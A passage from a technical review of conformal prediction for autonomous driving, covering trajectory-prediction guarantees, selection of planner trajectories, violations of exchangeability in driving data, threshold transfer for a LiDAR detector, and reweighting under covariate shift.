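In the second, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in the CARLA simulator, making a new plan twice a second for 30 seconds. It broke its safety distance in one of 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues say this confirms their theorem, but the experiment departed from the theorem in three ways:

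- They divided α by 30, although the run had 60 steps, because they had only 1,500 calibration scenes.
- For each look-ahead time, they used the smallest radius calibrated for any moment of the run.
- They relaxed the safety constraint with slack variables, which let a planner violate a constraint when it cannot satisfy it.

The result is better read as an ordinary test. With one failure in 100 runs, the binomial bound supports a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence, but only for the simulated intersection.

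### A different region for each situation

One set of radii for all traffic is too large for easy situations and too small for hard ones. When Long and colleagues calibrated on road users driving straight and tested on those turning, coverage fell from 90% to 67%.

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, calibrate the uncertainty of predictions separately for each kind of situation. They use nuPlan, a dataset of more than 1,300 hours of real driving, and a neural network that predicts several alternative futures over eight seconds. They measure errors along the road and across it, because a car can be far from its predicted position and still be in the expected lane. They use a copula, a statistical model of how errors at different time steps depend on one another, to cover all the steps together.

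They also estimate how much of each forecast a planner can use, by cutting the forecast off when a risk score based on the size of the region exceeds a limit. The last column gives this cutoff time for the 80% target.

| Situation | Average area, 80% target | Coverage | Average area, 90% target | Coverage | Usable part of 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 29 m² | 91.1% | 96 m² | 96.9% | 3.9 s |
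| "Roundabout" | 41 m² | 84.8% | 118 m² | 92.8% | 2.5 s |
| Lane change | 69 m² | 82.7% | 233 m² | 88.3% | 0.8 s |
| Intersection | 303 m² | 83.0% | 691 m² | 91.6% | 1.1 s |

At intersections, the average region for a 90% target is as large as a square with 26-metre sides. With a 95% target, at most half a second of the forecast is usable in any situation. The cut-off itself has no statistical guarantee, because it depends on adjustable parameters in the risk score.

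The coverage figures also rest on a lenient criterion. Shu and colleagues count a forecast as correct if the region around any one of the alternative futures contains the entire true path. Which alternative will occur is unknown when the planner chooses a path, so it would have to avoid the regions around all of them. The areas in the table are averages for a single region. The "roundabout" scenes are pick-up and drop-off areas, according to the paper's list.

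### The trajectory that the planner picks

Many planners generate a set of candidate trajectories, score them and drive the best one. A guarantee that holds for each candidate separately may not hold for the one chosen. Suppose there are 15 candidates, and each one's estimated clearance is too high with probability 10%. A planner that gives higher scores to larger clearances tends to pick a candidate whose clearance it has overestimated. The 15 error probabilities add up to 150%, so their sum gives no useful limit on the probability of such an error. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which calibrates the largest error over a whole trajectory, states that its guarantee does not hold for all candidates at once and that applying it to the chosen plan requires a further assumption.

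Chang and Ahmed (2026) avoid the problem in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* by calibrating after the choice. They first fix the whole procedure for generating, scoring and selecting trajectories, then calibrate only the clearance of the trajectory it selects.

Their method first estimates a margin m̂, using predictions of how other road users will move. It treats the car and each road user as rectangles, measures the gap along the car's length and across its width, and takes the larger of the two. A smoothed version of this margin never exceeds the true clearance, so any lower limit on the margin is also a lower limit on the clearance in metres. Once the recording shows what the others actually did, the true margin m is known. The nonconformity score is the overestimate, m̂ − m. Calibration gives a correction q, and the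 certificate for a new trajectory is

clearance ≥ m̂ − q, with probability at least 1 − α.

The method certifies a trajectory if m̂ − q is at least zero, which means the car should not touch anyone. Developers can also require a larger buffer.

Chang and Ahmed took 300 drive sessions from nuPlan, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They used one planning moment from each session, so that each session counted as one independent unit, and kept only moments with a moving road user nearby. At each moment, an existing planner, PDM-Closed, proposed 15 four-second trajectories. They calibrated on a random half of the sessions and tested on the other 150. The predictor covered at most 12 road users, but the true clearance took into account every recorded vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, so the estimated clearance could still be too high if the predictor had left out a road user.

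Two estimates of the margin were compared. The nominal estimate uses a single predicted future. The other samples many futures and averages the margin over the worst 30% or 10% of them, a tail-risk statistic called Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR).

| Estimate | Target error | Correction q | Coverage | Certified | Certified, but overlapping a road user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 10% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
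| CVaR, worst 30% | 10% | 0.03 m | 96.0% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Nominal | 5% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% | 0.7% |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 5% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 86.0% | 2.0% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 5% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% | 1.3% |

All six versions met their coverage target, so the tail-risk statistic, CVaR, mainly made the certificates more useful. A likely reason is that the nominal estimate is far too high in a few scenes, and the correction those scenes need applies to every scene. CVaR lowers the estimate mostly where the predicted futures disagree, so only a small correction is needed.

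Nobody drove the selected trajectories, so the other road users in the recordings were responding to a car that may have taken a different path. The certificates also do not apply to PDM-Closed as it normally drives, because Chang and Ahmed's selection rule picked a different candidate from the one PDM-Closed would have picked in 89 to 90% of the sessions.

### Three cities

The main guarantee covers an even mix of the three cities, not each city separately. Chang and Ahmed therefore repeated the calibration within each city at a target error of 10%, using 50 sessions for calibration and 50 for testing.

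| City | Correction, nominal | Coverage | Certified | Correction, CVaR (worst 10%) | Coverage | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.66 m | 88% | 88% | 0.24 m | 98% | 90% |
| Pittsburgh | 0.15 m | 92% | 92% | 0.03 m | 96% | 90% |
| Singapore | 2.70 m | 94% | 60% | 0.02 m | 98% | 88% |

With the nominal estimate, the correction in Singapore was 18 times the one in Pittsburgh. Chang and Ahmed trace this to several very large overestimates among Singapore's calibration sessions and warn against ranking the cities by difficulty. With 50 sessions, the correction is the 46th smallest score, so five bad sessions are enough to make it large. Boston's 88% could also be due to chance with so few sessions. The nuScenes data also give little reason to think that forecasts are harder in Singapore than in Boston. The 90th-percentile error of Long and colleagues' simple predictor was 23.9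 metres in one city and 23.7 metres in the other.

### Certified and too close

A passenger whose car has just certified a trajectory would like to know how often certified trajectories turn out to be unsafe. Chang and Ahmed's guarantee limits a different quantity, the probability that a trajectory is both certified and too close to someone:

P(certified and too close) ≤ α.

To get the error rate among certified trajectories, one has to divide by the share that receive a certificate:

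P(too close, given certified) = P(certified and too close) / P(certified) ≤ α / P(certified).

A 10% limit allows up to 100 of 1,000 trajectories to be certified despite being too close. If the method certifies 873, as it did with CVaR, up to 100/873 = 11.5% of the certificates could be wrong. With the nominal estimate, it certifies 687, so up to 14.6% could be wrong. A method that certified only 100 would satisfy the guarantee even if every certificate were wrong.

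A stricter target error lowers the limit on the error rate among certified trajectories by a smaller proportion, because fewer trajectories are certified. Halving the target to 5% reduced the share of trajectories certified with the nominal estimate to 40.7%, so the limit fell only from 14.6% to 12.3%.

The observed error rates were much lower. With CVaR and a 10% target, 131 of the 150 test trajectories received a certificate, and three of those (2.3%) overlapped another road user. If the sessions are independent, the binomial bound puts the true rate below about 5.8% with 95% confidence. For certified trajectories, this bound is stronger than the conformal guarantee, and it needs no new data.

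Statisticians have studied the general problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that coverage can fall far below its target among cases selected as interesting. The remedy it gives is to compute the threshold only from calibration cases that pass the same selection. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) formally defines this stronger guarantee, coverage conditional on selection.

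For a planner, the repair is simplest if the developers set the acceptance rule before calibrating, for example by accepting any trajectory with an estimated margin of at least half a metre. They can then calibrate on the accepted sessions alone, just as they would calibrate night drives separately. Chang and Ahmed's rule is harder to handle because its decision to accept a trajectory depends on the correction q, which comes from the calibration.

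Using a stricter limit for each candidate would not produce the stronger guarantee either. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reports a simulation with 2,000 datasets in which the analyst picks the option that looks best and applies a Bonferroni correction to its interval. The interval contained the option's true value with very high probability when the pick was in fact the best option, but missed it too often when the pick was not.

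### When the planner drives

Chang and Ahmed also let their method intervene while PDM-Closed drove a simulated car through 50 scenarios from 30 sessions. At each replanning step, the car kept the trajectory PDM-Closed chose if that trajectory's estimated margin was at least zero. Otherwise, it switched to the highest-scoring alternative that met this threshold, or kept the original if none did.

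The car kept the original choice in 5,043 of 5,409 steps. Its smallest clearance in each scenario averaged 1.238 metres, compared with 1.223 metres for PDM-Closed alone. The benchmark's overall score fell from 0.9437 to 0.9403, and the collision score did not change. Chang and Ahmed do not regard the small differences in clearance as evidence of greater safety.

The conformal guarantee does not cover this test, as the paper acknowledges. The car compared the raw estimate m̂ with zero, without subtracting the correction q. It also chose trajectories by a different rule from the one in the 300-session study, so that study's corrections would not have been valid anyway. Finally, each plan changed where the car was when it made the next one, whereas the study had calibrated on single planning moments from recorded drives.

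To get a valid guarantee, Chang and Ahmed would have to fix the complete driving policy, run it through separate calibration sessions and score each session by its worst overestimate. If they used half of the 30 sessions for this and set a 10% limit, the correction would be the largest of the 15 scores, so a single bad run would determine it for every future drive.

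## What does exchangeability require of driving data?

Conformal prediction depends on the data being equally likely to have arrived in any order. Fifteen sessions make a small calibration set, but this assumption is more plausible for them and a new session than for the thousands of planning steps inside them, because each step closely resembles the one before it. Everyday driving breaks the assumption in at least six ways.

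### The definition

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the scores of the calibration examples and Zₙ₊₁ the score of the next example. The scores are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n + 1,

(Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁).

Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, illustrate exchangeability with a bag of tiles. One person writes each value on a tile, puts the tiles in a bag, shakes it and hands it to someone who knows the joint distribution but not the original order. If the values are exchangeable, knowing the distribution doesn't help that person guess the order. A list of detector errors would not be exchangeable if the fleet first drove in snow in the last week of recording, because the largest errors would probably be at the end.

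Independent draws from one distribution Q always pass. The probability that the first score falls in a set A₁, the second in A₂ and so on is

Q(A₁) × Q(A₂) × … × Q(Aₙ₊₁),

and changing the order of the factors does not change their product.

Exchangeable data need not be independent. In one of Shafer and Vovk's examples, two coin tosses both come up heads with probability 0.41 and both tails with probability 0.41, while heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 0.09. Swapping the tosses leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the tosses are exchangeable, but heads on the first raises the chance of heads on the second from 50% to 82%. This happens if someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, then tosses it twice. A fleet might likewise receive one of two batches of cameras without anyone knowing which. A failure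 on one drive would then make a failure on the next more likely, but the drives would still be exchangeable as long as the calibration cars and the cars in use had cameras from the same batch.

### What "distribution-free" leaves out

Unlike many statistical methods, conformal prediction does not need a distribution that is smooth or has a known formula, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains. But exchangeable scores all have the same distribution, so the errors must follow the same distribution in use as in calibration.

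If the data a car meets on the road are not exchangeable with the calibration data, the calibration data place no limit on how low coverage can fall. For example, a distance estimator might have an interval of 1.8 metres either way, with 95% of its errors within 1.8 metres. If a knock to the camera then adds four metres to every estimate, the interval can contain the true distance only when the original error was larger than 1.8 metres, so coverage falls from 95% to at most 5%.

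The scores must have the same distribution in calibration and deployment, even if the images look different. Long and colleagues' simple predictor had almost the same errors in Boston and Singapore but lost coverage on turns, because its error depends on how people drive rather than where.

A mismatch can also raise coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated a trajectory predictor for 90% coverage on nuScenes road users moving slower than 5 metres per second. Coverage was 89.7% for other slow road users and 99.8% for faster ones. The paper attributes this robustness to a theorem that it mistakenly says requires exchangeability but not identical distributions; exchangeable values always have identical distributions. The 99.8% was measured on one predictor, and another could have fallen well short of the target.

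### Frames from the same drive

Driving data most often violates exchangeability because it includes consecutive frames. In nuScenes, consecutive labelled frames are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same position.

Suppose developers record ten drives of 100 frames each, and the error within a drive is the same in every frame. They pool all 1,000 frames and aim for 95% coverage, so they set the threshold at the error with rank ⌈1,001 × 0.95⌉ = 951, counting from the smallest. That rank falls among the 100 frames of the worst drive, so the threshold equals that drive's error. A new drive exceeds the largest of ten errors with probability 1/11, or 9.1%, rather than the intended 5%. If the developers had treated each drive as one unit, the method would have given an infinite threshold, which is correct for so few drives.

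Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, study the same problem using pupils in classrooms. Pupils in the same class tend to have similar test scores, so scores from K classes are not exchangeable with the score of a pupil from a new class. Their method gives each class a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its pupils. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite score that stands for the new class. The threshold is the lowest score with at least 1 − α of the total weight at or below it. Applied to driving, the method uses every frame from each drive, but the number of drives still determines what developers can guarantee. With ten drives, 9.1% of the weight is on the infinite score, so the threshold for a 5% error probability is infinite.

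This guarantee applies to one frame picked at random from the new drive. Developers can cover all its frames together by scoring each drive by its largest error. Chang and Ahmed prove that the result holds however strongly the moments within a session depend on one another. Pang and Margellos likewise require exchangeability only between whole trajectories. Using a larger unit, such as a whole drive, therefore fixes this violation of exchangeability but leaves far fewer examples.

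The longer the causes of error last, the larger the unit has to be. A nuScenes scene is a 20-second piece of a longer recording, so two scenes may share the same car, day and weather. If a smudge stays on a camera lens for a week, all of that car's drives in that week are closer to one example than to many.

There is also a case for pooling frames. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, examine why conformal prediction often works well on data that are not exchangeable. They ran simulations, with a million trials per setting, in which each error depended on the previous t errors. Coverage fell by an amount roughly proportional to t/n, where n is the number of calibration points. They also proved bounds of this kind for series whose statistical behaviour stays constant over time and whose dependence fades. If errors at ten frames a second stay related for 20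 seconds, t is 200. With 100,000 calibration frames, or just under three hours of video, the loss of coverage would be about 0.2 percentage points.

This result is reassuring when a car continues along the same motorway in the same weather. It is less relevant to a fleet operating over a year, because traffic, light and road types keep changing.

Even when average coverage is correct, dependence makes it harder to check. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) calculates how much the observed share of successes varies from one stretch of data to another. For n calibration points and m test points, the standard error is σ√(1/n + 1/m), where σ grows as successes and failures cluster together. With 1,000 calibration frames and 1,000 test frames, all independent, and a 90% target, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 85% would be strong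 evidence of a fault. If the frames succeed or fail in blocks of 20, the standard error is 6 points, and 85% could easily occur by chance. The paper also shows that for some series with very long-lasting dependence, the variation does not follow a bell curve.

### New places and new weather

Ries and colleagues list changes in weather, lighting and sensors among the likely violations of exchangeability for driving detectors. When Taylor and colleagues tested a single confidence threshold in fog, the share of missed objects exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits, so an unlucky calibration set cannot explain the failure.

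Using a larger unit, such as a whole drive instead of a single frame, does not help when the weather changes, because a sunny drive provides no more information about fog than a sunny frame does. Grouping the data by weather helps, but the car then has to identify the current weather, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably detect fog from camera images alone.

To cover new places, developers could in principle treat each city as one unit. The smallest error probability that n units can support with a finite threshold is 1/(n + 1). The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames in 150 scenes from two cities, so the smallest probability is 1 in 6,020 if the units are frames, 1 in 151 if they are scenes and 1 in 3 if they are cities. Cities are also unlikely to be exchangeable, because companies choose where to expand. If a company starts in dry, sunny cities and moves on to snowy ones,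 the later cities are harder to drive in than the earlier ones.

A standard dataset can also hide the effect of a new place. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) points out that the usual splits of nuScenes and of Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, separate recordings but not locations, so many validation images were taken close to where training images were. The paper is about networks that draw road maps from sensor data. These networks can benefit directly when a street also appears in their training data. If developers calibrate such a network on these validation images, the threshold will probably be too small for streets that were not in the training data.

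### Rare events recorded on purpose

Developers often collect extra night drives, near misses or staged pedestrian crossings, because ordinary driving provides so few. This changes the mix of conditions. If condition c makes up a share π_c of the driving and has an error rate A_c, the overall error rate is

A = Σ π_c A_c, summing over all conditions.

Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. A fleet that meets a tenth of its pedestrians at night would miss 3.8% of them overall. In a calibration set with equal numbers from day and night, the miss rate would be 11%, so the developers would choose an overcautious threshold. Adding thousands of staged crossings from a test track, where the detector performs well, would be more dangerous, because the error rate in the calibration set would then be lower than the one on the street.

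Any other deliberate selection of data narrows a guarantee in the same way. Chang and Ahmed's guarantee holds only for data drawn evenly from their three cities, at moments when a moving road user is nearby.

If a dataset is selected to contain more of one kind of event than ordinary driving does, counting whole drives instead of frames does not restore exchangeability, because drives with that kind of event are overrepresented too. The guarantee still holds if it applies only to that kind of event, as Luo and colleagues' limit on missed alarms applies only to unsafe situations.

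### Software updates

An update changes the scores even if the roads stay the same. Taylor and colleagues left their detector unchanged partly because retraining it would invalidate every calibration. Chang and Ahmed's correction would also stop being valid if the predictor or even the fallback behaviour changed, because either change can alter which trajectory the car picks, and therefore the error in its clearance estimate.

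Scores from the old software aren't valid for the new software, whatever unit is chosen. For a detector, developers can compute new scores with little effort by running the new version on the old labelled recordings, provided they didn't train it on them. But if a team tries 50 updates on one calibration set and keeps the version with the smallest errors, it has partly fitted the software to that set, and errors on the next drive will tend to be larger. Rescoring doesn't work when the cameras change, because the old recordings don't show what the new cameras would have seen.

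### Road users who react

Old recordings are also of limited use for a new planner, because the people in them responded to a car that drove differently. Suppose a planner keeps two metres from pedestrians because that was the calibrated prediction error. Pedestrians who once waited for a cautious car may now step back from a bolder one, or step out because it appears to leave them room. The forecast errors then change, and so does the distance the planner needs to keep.

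Treating a whole driving session as the unit can fix this. If the finished software drives every calibration session itself, each session's score includes other people's reactions to it, and the next session is produced in the same way. The sessions must take place on real roads, or in a simulator whose traffic reacts as real traffic does. The fix stops working if people's habits change. If drivers learn over several months that robotaxis always give way, they may start cutting in front of them, and the first month's sessions will no longer be exchangeable with the sixth month's.

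### Adversaries

An attacker who chooses inputs to make the car fail breaks exchangeability. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), a paper about software agents rather than cars, notes that the assumption fails if an attacker chooses inputs after seeing the calibration set, and excludes such attacks from its guarantee.

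A 5% error probability is an average over situations that nobody selected, so it need not hold when an attacker seeks out the situations that cause errors. If a detector overlooks people behind a certain kind of umbrella, ordinary pedestrians will rarely trigger the fault, but an attacker can carry that umbrella in front of every car. The attacker may also alter objects, and the traffic-sign networks in the verification competition failed under small changes despite high test scores.

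Adversarial attacks break exchangeability whether the unit of data is a frame or a whole drive, because an attacker can choose what happens in either one. Adding past attacks to the calibration set helps only if future attackers use the same methods equally often. A robustness proof is stronger here because it does not depend on how often an attack occurs.

### A LiDAR detector under changed conditions

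In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition still works in another, and how the answer depends on the unit. Their question comes from ISO 21448, a safety standard under which developers examine triggering conditions, the specific conditions of a scenario that set off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.

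The detector looks for cars in point clouds from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It combines four neural networks of the same design, called PointPillars, and reports a car only if at least three of them produce overlapping boxes. Patel and Jung used two measures of uncertainty, one that rises when the boxes overlap less and one that rises when the networks' average confidence falls. The software rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold and passes the others to the planner.

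Patel and Jung's performance target limits the average share of the software's accepted detections that are wrong. They calculate this share for each frame, then average it over all frames, counting a frame as zero if the software accepts nothing. A detection is wrong unless it matches an annotated car with an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration.

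They chose each threshold with *Learn then Test*, starting from the strictest candidate and allowing a 5% chance of error. They then applied the threshold unchanged to separate data from another condition. There were four pairs of conditions, each tested in both directions:

- near and far cars in KITTI, on either side of about 35 metres
- near and far cars in nuScenes, on either side of about 21 metres
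- clear weather and rain in nuScenes
- KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector

For each transfer, they computed a 95% confidence interval for the false-acceptance share in the new condition. They labelled the target "applicable" if the whole interval was within the limit, "not applicable" if it was all above the limit, and "not determined" otherwise. A detector with a "not determined" result may still exceed the limit.

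No condition had enough data to select a threshold for the 0.1% or 0.01% limit. The other three limits, with eight transfers, two uncertainty measures and five random data splits, gave 240 results. Of these, 168 gave a decision when Patel and Jung treated each frame as independent, but only 5 did when they treated each recorded sequence as one unit. All five were "applicable" results on nuScenes at the loosest limit, 10%.

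The reason is that the datasets have too few independent units. At a 1% limit, selecting a threshold takes at least 299 independent units without a false acceptance, and testing it takes another 368, because the test allows only half the error probability. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, and KITTI has 45 drives. After the random split, each test set had 9 to 12 rain scenes. By the same zero-failure formula, 12 scenes without a false acceptance could support a limit of about 26% at best.

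The results by frame do suggest that thresholds transfer badly. At the 1% limit, the target was not applicable in any of the five splits for one transfer, from nuScenes to KITTI with the overlap-based measure, and two of the distance transfers also failed in some splits. At 10%, transfers into far distance and into rain failed in at least four of the five splits for at least one measure, while transfers in the opposite directions always succeeded. Patel and Jung repeated the analysis by frame but kept each sequence on one side of each split. The consistent failures remained, so near-identical frames on both sides of the split did not cause them. Because the frames are not independent, however, the stated error probabilities do not hold, so the failures suggest poor transfer but do not prove it statistically.

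### Meeting the limit by rejecting real cars

Even the successful transfers at the 1% limit were of little practical use. In every split, the transferred thresholds accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the planner would not have received most of the cars the detector found. In nuScenes, the detector found only 40% of the marked cars, so accepting 29% of those would leave the planner with about one marked car in nine.

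The strict limit was the main cause, not the transfer. Thresholds that Patel and Jung chose and tested in the same condition did little better, with a median of at most 33%. Before any rejection, between 19% and 76% of all detections were wrong, depending on the condition. Many correct detections were as uncertain as the wrong ones, so a threshold strict enough to leave fewer than 1% wrong also removed most of the correct ones.

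The definition of the target makes this easy to overlook. Because a frame with no accepted detections counts as zero,

false-acceptance share ≤ P(the software accepts at least one detection in a frame).

A threshold that accepts something in only one frame in 200 can be wrong in at most 0.5% of frames, even if everything it accepts is wrong. The overlap-based threshold from KITTI met the limit on nuScenes this way, by accepting almost nothing. Patel and Jung therefore recommend reporting the share of correct detections a threshold accepts whenever it meets the limit, and setting a second target for missed objects.

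### Why the usual score missed the problem in rain

Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows four transfers that failed for at least one limit, with the values before and after conditions changed.

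| Transfer | Uncertainty measure | AUROC | Detections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Box overlap | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Box overlap | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Confidence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Box overlap | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

AUROC fell with distance, but it rose slightly in rain and strongly from nuScenes to KITTI. AUROC compares one wrong detection with one correct detection, so it does not depend on how many of each there are.

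The threshold worked as well in rain as in clear weather, but more of the detections in rain were wrong before it was applied. In clear weather, there were 33 wrong detections for every 67 correct ones. The threshold for the 10% limit reduced this to 12 wrong for every 88 correct, which cut the ratio of wrong to correct to 28% of its original value. Applying the same cut to the 42 wrong detections for every 58 correct ones in rain leaves about 17% wrong, which is what Patel and Jung measured.

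The average over frames, which the target limits, rose further, from 9% to 17%. Patel and Jung attribute this to a change in how the wrong detections were spread across frames. A frame counts as 10% in the average if one of its ten accepted detections is wrong, but as 100% if its only accepted detection is wrong.

The scale of the uncertainty values shifted between the datasets. Correct detections had a median uncertainty of 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, and wrong detections also had lower uncertainty on KITTI. A threshold set on nuScenes was therefore too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it cannot show such a shift.

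### Limits of the study

Patel and Jung tested one network design, one method of estimating uncertainty and one object class. They trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the usual schedule, which may partly explain why the detector found so few cars. The sensor, the location and the trained detector all differ between KITTI and nuScenes, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered.

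The rain result is also uncertain. A scene counted as rainy if its text description contained the word "rain", so the label covers both downpours and wet roads. The rain scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, and the AUROC values come from a single split with only 24 rain scenes. Some detections counted as wrong may have been real cars that the annotators had not marked. The five splits rearrange the same recordings, so the 240 results amount to far fewer than 240 separate tests. Treating each sequence as an independent unit is not fully safe either, because scenes from the same continuous recording are related, and nuScenes may contain fewer than 150 independent units.

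## Can the guarantee survive a change of conditions?

Patel and Jung used their clear-weather thresholds in rain without adjusting them, and several no longer met their limits. Statisticians have developed methods to correct a threshold before a system meets new conditions, or to keep correcting it afterwards. Most of these methods replace exchangeability with an assumption about how conditions change. One makes no such assumption, but it guarantees only an average error rate over time. The methods differ mainly in how much developers must know in advance about the change.

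### Giving old drives new weights

If rain will be more common in use than it was in the calibration set, each rainy calibration drive should count for more. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into weighted conformal prediction. It relies on the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how many times more common an input x is in use than in calibration. Calibration drive i receives the weight

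pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(Xₙ₊₁)],

where Xₙ₊₁ is the input on the new drive. The remaining weight, w(Xₙ₊₁) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite score that stands for the new drive's unknown error. The threshold is the smallest score with at least 1 − α of the total weight at or below it. If all the ratios are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

In the simplest case, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also uses as an example, the frequencies of two groups change. Suppose 10 of the 199 calibration drives for a distance estimator (about 5%) were in rain, but 30% of drives after deployment will be. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.05 = 6 for rain and 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 for dry weather.

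Nine calibration errors exceed the ordinary threshold of 1.8 metres. Suppose four of them come from rainy drives, at 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and the other five come from dry drives and are all below 2.5 metres. Then the error exceeds the threshold on 40% of rainy drives and 2.6% of dry ones. With the new mix of weather, it exceeds the threshold on about 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 2.6%, or 14%, of drives instead of the intended 5%. Reweighting raises the threshold as follows.

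| New drive | Weight of each rainy drive | Weight of each dry drive | Weight of the infinite score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In rain | 2.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% | 5 m |
| In dry weather | 3.0% | 0.37% | 0.37% | 4 m |

At most 5% of the weight may lie above the threshold. On a rainy drive, the infinite score takes up 2.9%, and the remaining 2.1% is less than the weight of one rainy calibration drive, so the threshold is the largest rain error. On a dry drive, one rainy calibration drive can lie above the threshold.

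Four metres is far more than is needed to cover the errors on dry drives. Separate thresholds for dry and rainy weather would suit dry drives better, but a separate 95% threshold needs at least 19 drives, and there are only ten rainy ones. Reweighting gives a finite threshold because its 95% guarantee holds only on average over the new mix of dry and rainy drives.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 noise measurements of NASA wing sections. In each of 5,000 random splits, they drew a test set that favoured some inputs over others. Against a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of these cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more from split to split with the weights, because a few heavily weighted examples largely determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is

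(Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)².

In the rain example this gives 86, so the 199 drives are worth fewer than half as many.

The weighted guarantee is also marginal, and it is harder to turn into one that holds for the particular calibration set in use. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one region of inputs and 0.99 elsewhere. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio is then as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller. With a largest ratio of 6, 199 drives would count as about 33 in such a bound.

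### What reweighting assumes

Weighted conformal prediction assumes covariate shift, which means that the inputs change in frequency but the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. In the example, rainy drives after deployment must resemble rainy drives in the calibration set. If the new rain is heavier, or a knock has moved the camera, the weights do not correct for that change.

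It also assumes that every kind of input encountered in use could have occurred in calibration. If the calibration set comes from a place where it never rains, the ratio for rain is 0.30/0, which is infinite. With the true ratio, on a rainy drive all the weight goes to the infinite score, and the software correctly reports that it cannot give a bound.

In practice, developers have to estimate the ratio, which can make the warning disappear. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply weighted conformal prediction to readable rules that classify the trajectories of robots and other moving systems. They estimate the ratio for each trajectory by comparing its distances to its nearest neighbours in the old and new data. They then clip very large and very small ratios to keep the calculation stable.

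Suppose all 199 calibration drives were dry and a developer clips the ratio for rain at 6. Each dry drive has a ratio of 0.70, so the infinite score receives 6/(199 × 0.70 + 6), or 4.1% of the weight. Because this is below 5%, the threshold is the second-largest dry error. It looks like any other threshold, although it was computed without any rainy drives. If the estimator fails on every rainy drive, coverage in use is at most 70%.

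Estimated ratios can be wrong even without such a gap. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, note that the true weights are rarely known, so they set an upper and a lower limit on each weight and widen the prediction to allow for every combination within those limits. In their tests on synthetic and biomolecular data, the predictions widened under stronger shifts and tightened with more data. The wider predictions protect developers only if the true weights fall within the limits.

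### Allowing for any shift up to a stated size

Developers who cannot say which inputs will become more common may still be able to limit how far conditions can change. Robust conformal prediction gives a guarantee for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. The simplest distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation between the scores in calibration and in use is at most ε, then

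coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − ε.

The proof takes one line. "The error is at most C" is one such event, so its probability can fall by at most ε.

To keep coverage at 1 − α, developers calibrate at 1 − α + ε. With 199 drives, a 95% target and an ε of 3%, they use the 196th smallest error instead of the 190th. With this many drives, they can allow for an ε of at most 4.5%, which requires using the largest error.

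Moving from 5% rain to 30% can change the distribution by up to 25 percentage points, so the formula guarantees only 70% coverage if the developers keep the threshold they set for 95% coverage. The true coverage in the example was about 86%. The bound is lower because it must also hold for an estimator that always succeeds in dry weather and always fails in rain.

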